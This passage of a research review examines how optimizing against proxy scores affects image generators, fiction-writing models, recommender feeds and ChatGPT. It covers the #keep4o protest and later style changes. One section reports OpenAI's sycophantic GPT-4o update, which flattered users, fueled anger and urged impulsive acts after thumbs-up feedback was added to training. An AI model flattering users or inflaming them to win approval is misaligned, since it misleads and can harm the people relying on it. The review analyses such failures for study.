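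The measured losses were much milder. Training on aesthetics left fidelity about level, and training on fidelity improved aesthetics. The theorem predicts that omitted features fall to their minimum under full optimization, but this training was far from full because it included a penalty for drift and the researchers kept whichever version did best on test prompts. The training method also mattered, since training on aesthetics alone with direct preference optimization lowered the fidelity figure to 46.4%.

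Training on all three scores kept most of the gain in aesthetics and gave the best fidelity. Lee and colleagues chose as good examples the pictures that no other picture for the same prompt matched or beat on every score. This selection method avoids weighting beauty against fidelity, although the training target still averages the three scores. Choosing examples by the sum of their scores worked nearly as well, with 61.2% on overall preference and 75.0% on aesthetics. Including beauty among the scores therefore seems to have mattered more than how they were combined.

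The trained generator did less well with human raters than on the aesthetic predictor. Raters compared pictures for 200 prompts and chose the trained generator's picture as the better-looking one 54.5% of the time. Some of the difference from 79.2% is expected, because people disagree with one another and the raters were also told that good pictures follow the text. Even so, a large win on an aesthetic score may correspond to a small improvement for viewers.

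### When the scores rise and people's ratings fall

Held-out scores are proxies too, so they can all be wrong together. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a version of FLUX with several methods, all using HPSv2.1 as the reward, and compared four automatic scores with human ratings. Ten trained annotators rated pictures for 500 prompts, five to a prompt. The last column shows how often they gave the top rating, "excellent", for aesthetics. PickScore is on a scale 100 times larger than before.

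| Method | HPSv2.1 (the reward) | Aesthetic score | PickScore | ImageReward | Excellent aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.289 | 5.87 | 22.67 | 1.12 | 9.8% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.90 | 22.98 | 1.20 | 6.6% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 6.02 | 22.80 | 1.22 | 8.5% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 6.03 | 23.03 | 1.22 | 8.7% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 6.19 | 23.04 | 1.12 | 40.5% |

ReFL, DanceGRPO and Direct-Align raised all four automatic scores, yet people rated fewer of their pictures excellent. The declines in aesthetics were small, but ratings of realism and overall quality also fell. A developer who relied on the three held-out scores would have concluded that all three methods worked.

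Shared biases probably explain much of this. According to Shen and colleagues, HPSv2 gives higher scores to reddish pictures, PickScore to purple ones and ImageReward to overexposed ones. A held-out score can reveal that an optimizer is exploiting one of these biases. But reward models also tend to give higher scores to smooth pictures with little detail, and a held-out score with the same bias will rise as an optimizer smooths everything. Similarly, if several reward models all learned from raters who liked thoroughness, all their scores could rise as a condolence letter got longer. And no held-out score can reveal the loss of a quality, such as tranquility, that none of the scores measures.

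Shen and colleagues' method, SRPO, had the opposite result. It scores each picture against two versions of the prompt, one with a wanted description added, such as "realistic photo", and one with an unwanted description, such as "CG render". The reward is the difference between the two scores. A general bias toward red raises both scores, so it largely cancels out. The share of pictures rated excellent for aesthetics rose from 9.8% to 40.5%, and for realism from 8.2% to 38.9%. The HPSv2.1 score was unchanged, so a developer who chose methods by that score would have rejected the one that people liked best.

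This is good evidence that optimization can make pictures more attractive to people, although much of the improvement may come from removing an artificial gloss. The method needed only a name for the desired quality, not a definition, but the reward model must have learned that name. It worked well for "painting", which is common in the reward model's training data, and less well for "cyberpunk", which is rarer. It is unclear whether "tranquil" would work.

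### Predictable prose

Much of the evidence on prose comes from comparing trained models' writing with people's. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) used short stories from *The New Yorker* and from workshops for skilled writers. For each sentence, Sui gave a language model the story up to that point and had it write a continuation of the same length. The model then calculated the probability of its own words and of the author's.

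The first measure is surprisal, the average negative logarithm of the probability of each token. Across 28 models, the authors' sentences had about two to four times the surprisal of the models' own. Most of this gap comes from the method, because a model generates words to which it assigns high probability, so its own text will nearly always have lower surprisal than someone else's. When Sui had an independent model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, score the text of four other models, the authors' text had only 1.02 to 1.16 times the surprisal of the models' text.

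A second measure, pointwise mutual information, holds up better. It measures how much the story so far helps to predict the next passage:

$$\text{PMI} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log P(t_i \mid \text{story}, t_{<i}) - \log P(t_i \mid t_{<i})\right]$$

Here $t_i$ is a token in the passage, $t_{<i}$ is the part of the passage before it, and $n$ is the number of tokens. According to the independent model, the typical value for *New Yorker* authors was 1.31, meaning that each token was on average about 3.7 times as probable with the story as context as without it. For the four models, the values were 1.73 to 1.93, or about 5.6 to 6.9 times, so their sentences followed more predictably from what came before. This gap was also much smaller than when each model scored itself, but it was in the same direction for all four models and both collections of stories.

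The difference seems to matter more in fiction. When eight models scored themselves on a separate collection of texts, the gap in this measure was 2.15 for creative writing, 1.71 for essays and 1.73 for news.

It is less clear how much of this comes from preference training. Sui compared base models with versions that had gone through post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. On the *New Yorker* stories, the authors' writing already had 2.1 to 2.3 times the surprisal of the base models' writing. After post-training, the ratio rose from 2.21 to 3.90 for Gemma 3 4B but hardly changed for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B. On the second measure, which Sui considers the stronger evidence, post-training widened the gap for seven of the eleven models with both versions, narrowed it for three and left it unchanged for one.

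Sui concludes that post-training does the most to widen the gap. The surprisal figures support this better than the second measure does. Post-training usually combines training on example replies with preference training, and the comparison does not separate their effects. The independent model scored only post-trained models, so it is unclear how much of the base models' gap would remain under the same check.

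Decoding, the procedure for choosing each word from the model's probabilities, did not cause the gap, because Sui sampled from the full probabilities. Many applications discard the least likely words first, which would make the prose even more predictable.

More surprising prose is not necessarily better. A mourner, for example, may welcome some predictable sentences in a condolence letter. Sui scored the passages with the reward model that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained on expert edits. Surprisal correlated with quality at about 0.07 for human authors and 0.11 for models, so it accounts for at most around 1% of the variation in quality. In about a third of the tests, quality peaked at high but not extreme surprisal. The quality score is also a proxy, so these results have the same weakness as the held-out image scores.

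### Sameness across many outputs

Predictable text can still vary between models, but it appears to vary less than human writing. In Sui's check, continuations by Qwen, OLMo and Gemma models were more predictable to Llama than the authors' sentences, although different organizations built these models. This suggests that the models make similar predictions about how a story will continue. The evidence is indirect, and the models were small by current standards. Sui also cites West and Potts (2025), who found that base models were more creatively diverse than post-trained ones, and Doshi and Hauser (2024), who found that AI assistance made individual work more creative but made different people's work more similar.

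Raters who compare two letters cannot see this kind of loss, and their preference for familiar wording would make it worse. To detect the loss, a developer has to compare many outputs at once, as Hwang and Sung did with pictures.

### Training that improved stories

Optimizing against a score can also improve prose. Li and colleagues used their reasoning reward model to train a 72-billion-parameter model to write stories. The story-writing model produced several continuations of a story, and the researchers picked one at random as a reference. Each of the others received a reward of +1 if the reward model ranked it above the reference and −1 if not.

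Human annotators then compared stories for 300 new prompts. They preferred the trained writer to the version before this training in 72.4% of comparisons, preferred the earlier version in 17.5% and called the rest ties. The trained writer won 59.1% of comparisons against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model in 2025, and lost 25.4%. The quality of the reward model also mattered, as annotators preferred the trained writer 62.7% of the time over one trained the same way with a standard reward model, whose accuracy was close to chance.

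A reward model whose rankings differ from screenwriters' on nearly a third of pairs can therefore still improve writing. This fits the mathematical result that weak optimization of an imperfect proxy can help. People judged the final stories, so the evidence of improvement does not depend on another learned score. But the stories had to follow an outline and keep characters consistent, so many of the wins could have come from better plotting rather than more graceful writing.

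A comparison at the end of training also cannot show whether more training would have kept improving the stories or started to make them worse. To find out, researchers would need people to compare the stories at several stages of training.

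## Recommender systems: engagement, surveys and visual taste

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos and products people see online. Companies have tuned them to recorded behavior for about two decades, so they offer the longest record of what optimization does to values that the optimized measure leaves out. Unlike an assistant, a recommender only picks from things people have already made. It also learns mostly from what users do, whereas developers at least ask raters which of an assistant's replies is better.

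### What a ranking formula counts

Engagement is any recorded action on an item, such as a click, a like, a share or time spent watching. To rank a feed, a platform predicts how likely a user is to take each action on each item, multiplies every prediction by a weight, and adds up the results. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that Twitter's algorithm used ten such predictions in April 2023, including whether a user would reply, retweet or linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. A simplified formula for videos might be

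$$\text{score} = w_1 P(\text{like}) + w_2 P(\text{comment}) + w_3 P(\text{share}) + w_4\,(\text{expected watch time})$$

Suppose a recommender scores videos by adding watch time to weighted reactions, where a like has a weight of 1, a comment 10 and a share 20. One video shows a quiet garden, and another of the same length shows two neighbors arguing over a hedge. Viewers watch both to the end. The garden video gets a like from 10% of them, a comment from 0.2% and a share from 0.5%, which adds up to 0.22 per viewer. The argument video gets 5%, 3% and 2%, which adds up to 0.75. Watch time adds the same amount to each, so the argument video ranks higher. If the garden video gave every viewer twice as much pleasure but nobody clicked more or watched longer, its score would stay the same.

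Real formulas are more complicated. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. It reports that formulas often have hundreds of extra terms, and that platforms often try to choose weights that maximize retention, meaning how reliably people come back. Participants thought that actions showing effort or intent, such as bookmarking an item or writing a long comment, predict retention better than quick ones. So the garden video could score higher if many viewers saved it, but their pleasure affects the score only through what the platform records.

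### When people keep watching things they don't value

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. The platform in their model can make this mistake even though it wants its users to be happy.

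The model divides a user into an impulsive self and a thoughtful self, and counts only the thoughtful self's preferences as what the user really wants. Each item is worth $\bar{v}$ on average to the thoughtful self, who could get $W$ from doing something else instead. After each item, the thoughtful self stays interested with probability $q$. But with probability $p$ an item hooks the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one whether or not the thoughtful self is done. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality "moreishness". For a user who visits the platform, the average session length $T$ and the average net value $S$ are

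$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the time the user is glad to be there, and the second covers the time after that, when the user can't stop. If $S$ would be negative, the user stays away. The table applies the formulas to made-up values, starting from $W = 1$, $\bar{v} = 1.5$, $q = 0.9$ and $p = 0$.

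| Change in content | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 |
| Each item is worth more ($\bar{v}$ = 2) | 10 | 10 |
| Interest lasts longer ($q$ = 0.93) | 14 | 7 |
| Stopping is harder ($p$ = 0.8) | 14 | 1 |
| Stopping is harder still ($p$ = 0.83) | 15 | 0 |

A platform that sees sessions grow from 10 items to 14 can't tell from that whether its users are better off. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only the moreishness of its content, the level that makes sessions longest gives the user no net value. Above that level, the user quits abruptly. If more moreish content is also more enjoyable, engagement and value can rise together for a while, but value then falls, reaching zero when engagement is at its maximum.

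The second row of the table matters most for beauty. The formula for session length does not include an item's value, so doubling the user's net benefit leaves engagement unchanged. In practice, more beautiful videos would probably hold people's interest for longer, so engagement would reflect some of the improvement. Calm is more likely to lose out, because a video that leaves someone content to put the phone down has low moreishness almost by definition.

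Nobody has measured these quantities for a real platform, but Milli and colleagues compared an engagement-ranked feed with what people say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

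Users rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent tweets, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it.

The algorithm's tweets also made readers feel angrier (by 0.27 standard deviations), more anxious (0.12), sadder (0.09) and happier (0.12). The researchers had expected the algorithm to reduce anger, anxiety and sadness, because they thought a platform would want people to leave in a good mood. They didn't ask participants how calm they felt, but a feed that intensifies all four emotions is unlikely to be restful.

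To see what a feed based on stated preferences might look like, the researchers took the roughly twenty tweets each person had judged and picked the ten that person most wanted. These were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices, but mainly because people had removed tweets from the other political side, so the feed could also reinforce what they already believed. It is hard to know how a full feed would turn out, because there were only about twenty tweets to choose from and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall.

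Both the model and the audit suggest that a platform should not rely only on how people behave when it shows them items one at a time. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) proposes recommending several items at once, a partial remedy that needs no survey. In its model, the policies that maximize engagement differ from those that maximize users' benefit, but showing several items together lets users discover better ones with little loss of engagement.

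### What engagement gets right

Recommender systems collect far more engagement data than survey answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that shows a one-question survey on about 0.5% of video views. Fewer than 2% of those surveys get a response, so the company gets at most about one answer for every ten thousand views, while every view produces a watch time.

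Engagement also seems to measure something that people want. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed. Over the next three months, those users spent an average of 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Twitter has kept some users on a chronological feed since 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer tweets a day, according to a 2022 paper. These comparisons test the full ranking system, which uses more than engagement predictions, but they suggest that people still use a ranked feed more even after several years.

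It is less clear how much this proves about value. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, people keep visiting as long as their net value is above zero, so a platform that measured only return visits would not notice net value falling from 5 to 1. Real users have different alternatives, so some would leave earlier. Retention would therefore be a better guide to value than it is in the model, though still a poor one for people who stay out of habit.

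Optimizing for retention can protect quality if platforms measure retention for long enough. Cunningham and colleagues recount that Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users, mainly terms that demoted clickbait and pages full of ads. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and was rising after three months.

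These results are encouraging for beauty only if ugliness also drives people away. Clickbait disappoints people each time they click, which gives them a reason to use a platform less. A feed that is slightly plainer than it could be may never annoy anyone enough to leave.

### Beauty as a clue and as a goal

Researchers can directly measure how well popularity tracks beauty. In *An Image is Worth More than a Thousand Favorites*, Schifanella, Redi and Aiello (2015) had crowd workers rate about 10,000 photos from Flickr, where users can mark pictures they like as favorites. At least five people judged each photo on a five-point scale from "unacceptable" to "exceptional". Perceived beauty correlated at 0.43 with the number of favorites, so favorites partly predict beauty but leave most of it unexplained. Some photos with almost no favorites were extremely appealing.

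The correlation is probably lower on the site as a whole. The researchers deliberately included many popular photos, although about 98% of Flickr photos had very few favorites, and oversampling the extremes tends to raise a correlation. But a photo may have few favorites because hardly anybody has seen it. A formula that predicts how likely people are to favorite a photo once they see it could partly correct for this, though not for viewers who love a photo without clicking on anything.

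The researchers then trained a model on the beauty ratings and searched nearly 9 million photos for beautiful ones with five favorites or fewer. The photos it found had the same median beauty rating as the most popular photos on the site, and an average only 1.5% lower. The model did better than models trained on older collections of rated photographs, which come mostly from photography contests and contain few ordinary pictures. So a platform can find beautiful photos that its users have overlooked if it asks people to rate beauty and searches for photos like the ones they rate highly. The ratings partly measure technical skill, though, since the instructions defined the lower grades by faults such as blur and bad framing.

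*Visually Aware Recommendation with Aesthetic Features* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2019) used ratings of beauty differently, to predict what Amazon customers would buy. The researchers started with a neural network trained on 250,000 photographs that people had rated from 1 to 10. The network had also learned to recognize photographic styles, such as complementary colors. The researchers dropped the styles that concern camera settings, ran pictures of clothes, shoes and jewelry through the network, and based their predictions on its internal description of each picture.

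On jewelry, the full system beat the best competing method by 7.16% on a measure of how well its ten recommendations matched people's purchases, and by 8.64% on a measure that also rewards putting the right items near the top. Part of the gain came from changes other than the aesthetic features, such as accounting for the time of year. In a separate comparison on jewelry, the aesthetic features alone did about as well as ordinary image features, which mostly identify what a picture shows. Using both did best, so the aesthetic features added some information about what people buy.

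The system uses beauty only to predict purchases, so better features can help it detect beauty without making it favor beautiful items. If customers in a wet city mostly buy ugly waterproof boots, it will learn to recommend them, however accurately it detects that they are ugly. That may be just what the customers want. But if someone would have loved a more beautiful pair and never saw one, there is no purchase for the system to learn from.

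Purchases do reflect some of people's taste. Yu and colleagues found that customers bought lighter colors in spring and summer and darker ones in autumn and winter, and that children's clothes were far more brightly colored than adults'. Some of this must reflect what shops stocked. Still, a recommender that learned these patterns would suit people's taste better than one that ignored color, even if it were trained only to predict sales.

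*AesRec* (2026), a newer dataset for recommending outfits, comes closer to making beauty a goal. It adds explicit scores for qualities such as visual harmony and how well the pieces' styles go together. AI models that can interpret images assigned the scores, using criteria from fashion and the clothing trade. A recommender can therefore weigh an outfit's look separately from what people buy, but the scores reflect the criteria and the models' judgments, which may not match the wearer's taste.

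### Asking users

Asking users is the most direct way to learn about enjoyment that leaves no trace in their behavior. A platform shows a random sample of users a question about a particular item, trains a model to predict the answers, and adds the model's predictions to the ranking formula. Random sampling gives more weight to people who rarely click on anything than likes and comments do, since a small share of users often produces most of those. The same problem could affect the thumbs-up data that companies collect from users of AI assistants.

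Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were already using such surveys. One reported that predicted answers typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the actual ones. Predictions that weak are not much use for a single viewing, but they could still shift a feed in the right direction across millions of viewings.

The wording of a survey question also matters, since asking whether people like a post can produce very different answers from asking whether it is good for the world. People give most things a 4 or 5 out of 5, so YouTube once used a scale that ran from "not good" through three kinds of good to "absolutely outstanding". A similar scale might help measure beauty, where the aim is to separate lovely things from acceptable ones.

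Three recent systems show what happens when a platform uses survey answers. Li and colleagues asked people "Are you satisfied with this video?" and let them answer satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. To stop billions of clicks from outweighing a few answers, they gave the survey its own parameters in the ranking network and kept the behavioral data from changing them. They then used a version of direct preference optimization to train the main ranking to agree with the survey part. They tested the system for a week in two parts of the platform.

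In January 2026 Meta described how it asks viewers of Reels, Facebook's short videos, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" on a scale from 1 to 5. The company converted the answers to yes or no and trained a small model to predict them. Videos with high predictions get a modest boost in the ranking, and videos with low ones move down. The model identified whether a video matched someone's interests with 71.5% accuracy, compared with 59.5% for Meta's earlier rules. The company then tested it on more than 10 million users.

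Other Meta researchers asked people how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this" (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, *Retentive Relevance*). In a 14-day experiment, they ranked videos higher or lower according to the predicted answer.

| System | What the survey asked about | Change in survey answers | Change in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Satisfaction with the video | "Satisfied" up 0.5% to 0.9% | Watch time up 0.5% to 0.6% |
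| Meta | Match with interests | High ratings up 5.4%, low ratings down 6.8% | Total engagement up 5.2% |
| Bakhshi and colleagues | Likelihood of returning | Not reported | Sessions per user up 0.03% |

In the first two systems, people's answers improved and they also used the platform more, so a company can survey users without losing engagement. In the third, complaints fell too, with 2.6% fewer people marking a video "not interested". None of the surveys asked about beauty or calm. Meta says that a good match with someone's interests includes mood and production style as well as topic, so its question may partly capture beauty and calm. But a keen gardener could truthfully rate a frantic, ugly video about pruning as a very good match because of its topic.

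The small model for Reels takes as inputs the main system's predictions of likes, shares and other actions, along with features of the video. If quiet enjoyment has little connection with any of these, the model can't predict it, and the people who reported it in the survey will have little effect on anyone's feed. Li and colleagues treat agreement with behavior as evidence that their survey is valid. Some agreement is reassuring, since people who say they are satisfied should not be skipping most of the video, but a survey is useful only where it differs from behavior.

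All three teams presented higher retention as a sign of success, and Bakhshi and colleagues also based their survey question on it, asking people about returning. They compared this question with two others, which asked whether a video was worth the viewer's time and whether it matched the viewer's interests. A model that used people's past activity predicted next-day use with 78% accuracy, and adding their answers about returning raised this to 83%. The answers to the other two questions made no significant difference. Some of the advantage may come from people knowing their own habits, because someone who opens an app every morning can say they will be back whatever they have just watched.

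The result doesn't mean that the other questions are worse, since a video can be well worth someone's time without affecting whether they open the app tomorrow. But a company that chooses its survey questions by how well they predict retention will tend to drop the ones that measure anything else. This is close to value capture, except that here retention, the convenient measure, determines which questions stay in the survey that was meant to correct it.

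The public cases are also a biased sample, because companies are more likely to launch and write about a survey model if it raises both satisfaction and use. These cases therefore can't show what a company does when the two conflict. However, Cunningham and colleagues report that most platforms give substantial weight to measures of quality even though this loses them some engagement, at least at first. Many do so because they expect to gain users in the long run or want to satisfy advertisers and regulators, but Cunningham and colleagues also list ethical reasons. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

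Tranquility would need a different kind of survey, because it depends on the whole session more than on any one video. Platforms have found it hard to detect effects on how people feel overall. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes in ranking usually shift measures like well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between users with a major new ranking system and users who had gone without it for six months. Workshop participants suggested testing larger changes and asking about a single session rather than about life in general. A platform could try a much quieter feed and ask people how calm they felt after their last visit. If they felt calmer but closed the app sooner, the company would have to decide which result counted as success.

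## Assistants in public use

In April 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had to weigh conflicting evidence about a new version of its main model, GPT-4o. Users in a trial liked it, but some of the company's own testers felt that something was wrong with it.

### An update that users liked

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025, and OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in the first year. The April 25, 2025 update made it noticeably sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

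OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. Training rewards a reply according to several signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

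Changing the weights of the training signals can make an assistant favor flattery over candor, even if each signal works as before. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering reply 1.5 points higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user feedback has the rest, the candid reply scores 0.5 points higher overall. If the primary signal's share falls to 50%, the flattering reply scores 0.25 points higher.

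The real update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and did not describe an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the thumbs-up data is a likely but unproven cause.

Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behavior, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model in sessions it informally calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive user data, decided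 within three days to withdraw it, and later called the launch the wrong decision.

This is good evidence that people can sense a problem that a company's metrics miss, but weaker evidence that testers could protect a quality like grace. Sycophancy was easy to name once people had noticed it, and OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged it, so the company could add a test for it. It was also obvious enough for OpenAI to see within a weekend, whereas prose that gets slightly plainer with each update might never alarm anyone. OpenAI did not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so it is hard to know how much to trust their hunches.

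The episode bears more on calm than on beauty, because the trial users liked an assistant that fueled anger. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Somebody who is furious with a coworker may well click thumbs-up when the assistant agrees, then send an email and regret it an hour later, but the click records only the first reaction. OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and would block a launch over qualitative concerns even when user trials looked good.

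### What people missed about GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users. When it announced GPT-4o's final retirement the following January, OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as "creative ideation" to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

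*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Some people had named their assistant and thought of it as an individual who could not move to another model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Others complained that GPT-5 was less creative and less nuanced.

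Flattery could explain part of the reaction. OpenAI had already withdrawn the flattering April update, so the version people missed in August was an earlier, more balanced one, but it could still have been more flattering than GPT-5 or more willing to act as a companion. Some of the perceived loss of warmth was probably intentional. OpenAI had presented lower emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, and Fortune (2026) reported that users found the later GPT-5.2 different partly because of added guardrails, some of which discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o.

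Attachment could explain much of the reaction to GPT-5 even if it wrote as well as the earlier model. People who have confided in an assistant for a year may reject a replacement for the same reason they would reject a stranger. A Japanese commenter quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) described the earlier model as warmer, like a close friend, and reported crying all morning. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several generations of GPT models, tested users' claims that the newer ones had turned cold. It concluded that something other than empathy had changed.

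Thin evidence suggests that GPT-4o also had a literary quality that GPT-5 lacked. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new models, paraphrases a user who had asked for critiques of fiction. According to this user, GPT-4o picked up on symbolism, irony and subtext without being asked, while GPT-5 made things up and pretended to have read the story. Noticing such things unprompted is close to the sensitivity that Sibley called taste, though pretending to have read a story is an error that an ordinary test could detect. By contrast, Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, published that same month, described GPT-5 as clearly better than OpenAI's earlier models at creative writing.

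Some of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change. Lai found that posts describing it with words like "forced" were much more likely to talk about users' rights (52%, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice). This doesn't establish that the lack of choice caused the protest, because only 31 posts used such words, and calling a change "forced" already implies a complaint about rights. But the model's style, its guardrails and the user's ability to choose all changed in the same week, which makes their effects hard to separate.

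A blind test could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could show former GPT-4o users unlabeled pairs of replies to their own requests, one from each model. If people still preferred GPT-4o's condolence letters and story critiques, the quality of the writing would have to be part of the explanation. If they preferred these only when they knew GPT-4o had written them, attachment would be more likely. Including some replies that politely disagreed with the user would help detect a taste for flattery.

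The protest posts show that a model can do better on a company's tests and still lack something that a group of its users cared about a great deal. They contain far more about companionship than about sentences, so I would be overstating the evidence if I treated the protest as a demand for better prose.

### When writing quality slipped

In January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had let writing quality slip in GPT-5.2, then its newest model. When someone at a public meeting with developers asked about complaints that the model wrote unwieldy prose, he replied, "I think we just screwed that up," and said he hoped later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2's writing quality was "screwed up" by OpenAI* (2026) reports that users had found GPT-5.2's writing harder to read and less fluid than that of earlier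 models, especially GPT-4.5. Both this article and Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI "Screwed Up" GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* report his explanation that OpenAI had put its limited resources into coding and reasoning.

This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which a worker neglects the tasks that an employer can't measure, except that here the company was dividing its own attention. Coding and reasoning are easier to test than prose, since one can check, for example, whether a program runs. But Altman did not say that OpenAI prioritized them for this reason. Coding tools also bring in customers, and a company could neglect writing for that reason even if it could measure writing perfectly. The admission also doesn't show that training on helpfulness made the writing worse, since neglect could have had the same result.

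Three days after the meeting, OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement. It said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that improvements to personality and creative ideation were now in place. Those improvements are compatible with GPT-5.2's poor prose, since a model can be warm and full of ideas but write clumsy paragraphs. Still, OpenAI was using GPT-5.2 as part of its case that people no longer needed GPT-4o.

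Between January and May 2026, OpenAI made a series of changes to tone and style, which OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January 22 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, with a tone that adapts better to context |
| February 10 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded in tone |
| March 3 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer unnecessary caveats and less overly declarative phrasing |
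| March 16 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
| May 28 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Easier to read, with fewer overly long or bullet-heavy replies |

The March 3 note says problems of tone and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks", and attributes the changes to user feedback. So complaints can partly make up for a missing measure. The January 22 change also took little work, because OpenAI rewrote the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation instead of retraining the model.

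Most of these changes removed faults that people could name, such as caveats, teasers or bullet points. Sibley thought that rules could remove such faults, though they can't guarantee grace. A condolence letter is better without bullet points and teasers, but it may still be generic enough to send to anyone.

Outside opinion suggests that the writing did recover. Every, a technology publication that tests new models, wrote in its *Vibe Check* (2026) that GPT-5.5 was better at writing than any OpenAI model its staff had used since GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. This doesn't establish whether it wrote as well as GPT-4.5, let alone much better, as Altman had hoped. OpenAI kept adjusting the style of later models. 9to5Mac reported that a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday chat would give more direct answers with less unnecessary formatting. In October 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6.1 Terra in ChatGPT Work, Codex,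 and the API* (2026) advertised that model for "clear, natural writing". None of these descriptions by companies and reviewers comes with a blind comparison in which readers judged the old and new models' prose.

### What users mention unprompted

The largest count of what users say they value also comes from the #keep4o protest. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to sort them. Of these, 22,879 contained an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it. Each post could count toward at most two reasons.

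| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of the relationship | 36.7% |
| Interaction style and quality of replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11.4% |

Neither beauty nor calm has its own category. Beauty would probably fall under style and quality, which covers naturalness, empathy and understanding of context. Calm could fall there too, or under trust, which includes emotional support and a sense of safety. Only 749 posts, about 3% of those with a reason, gave style and quality alone, while 2,944 combined it with trust and the relationship. For these users, how the model wrote seems to have been hard to separate from how they felt about it.

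Unlike the protesters, NVIDIA's paid raters seldom mentioned style or empathy in their written reasons, but they had been told to focus on substance and were judging single replies to other people's requests. The protesters had used one model for months and had just lost it, or were about to. People may not mention an assistant's manner until it changes. If so, ratings of single replies would miss much of that manner's value.

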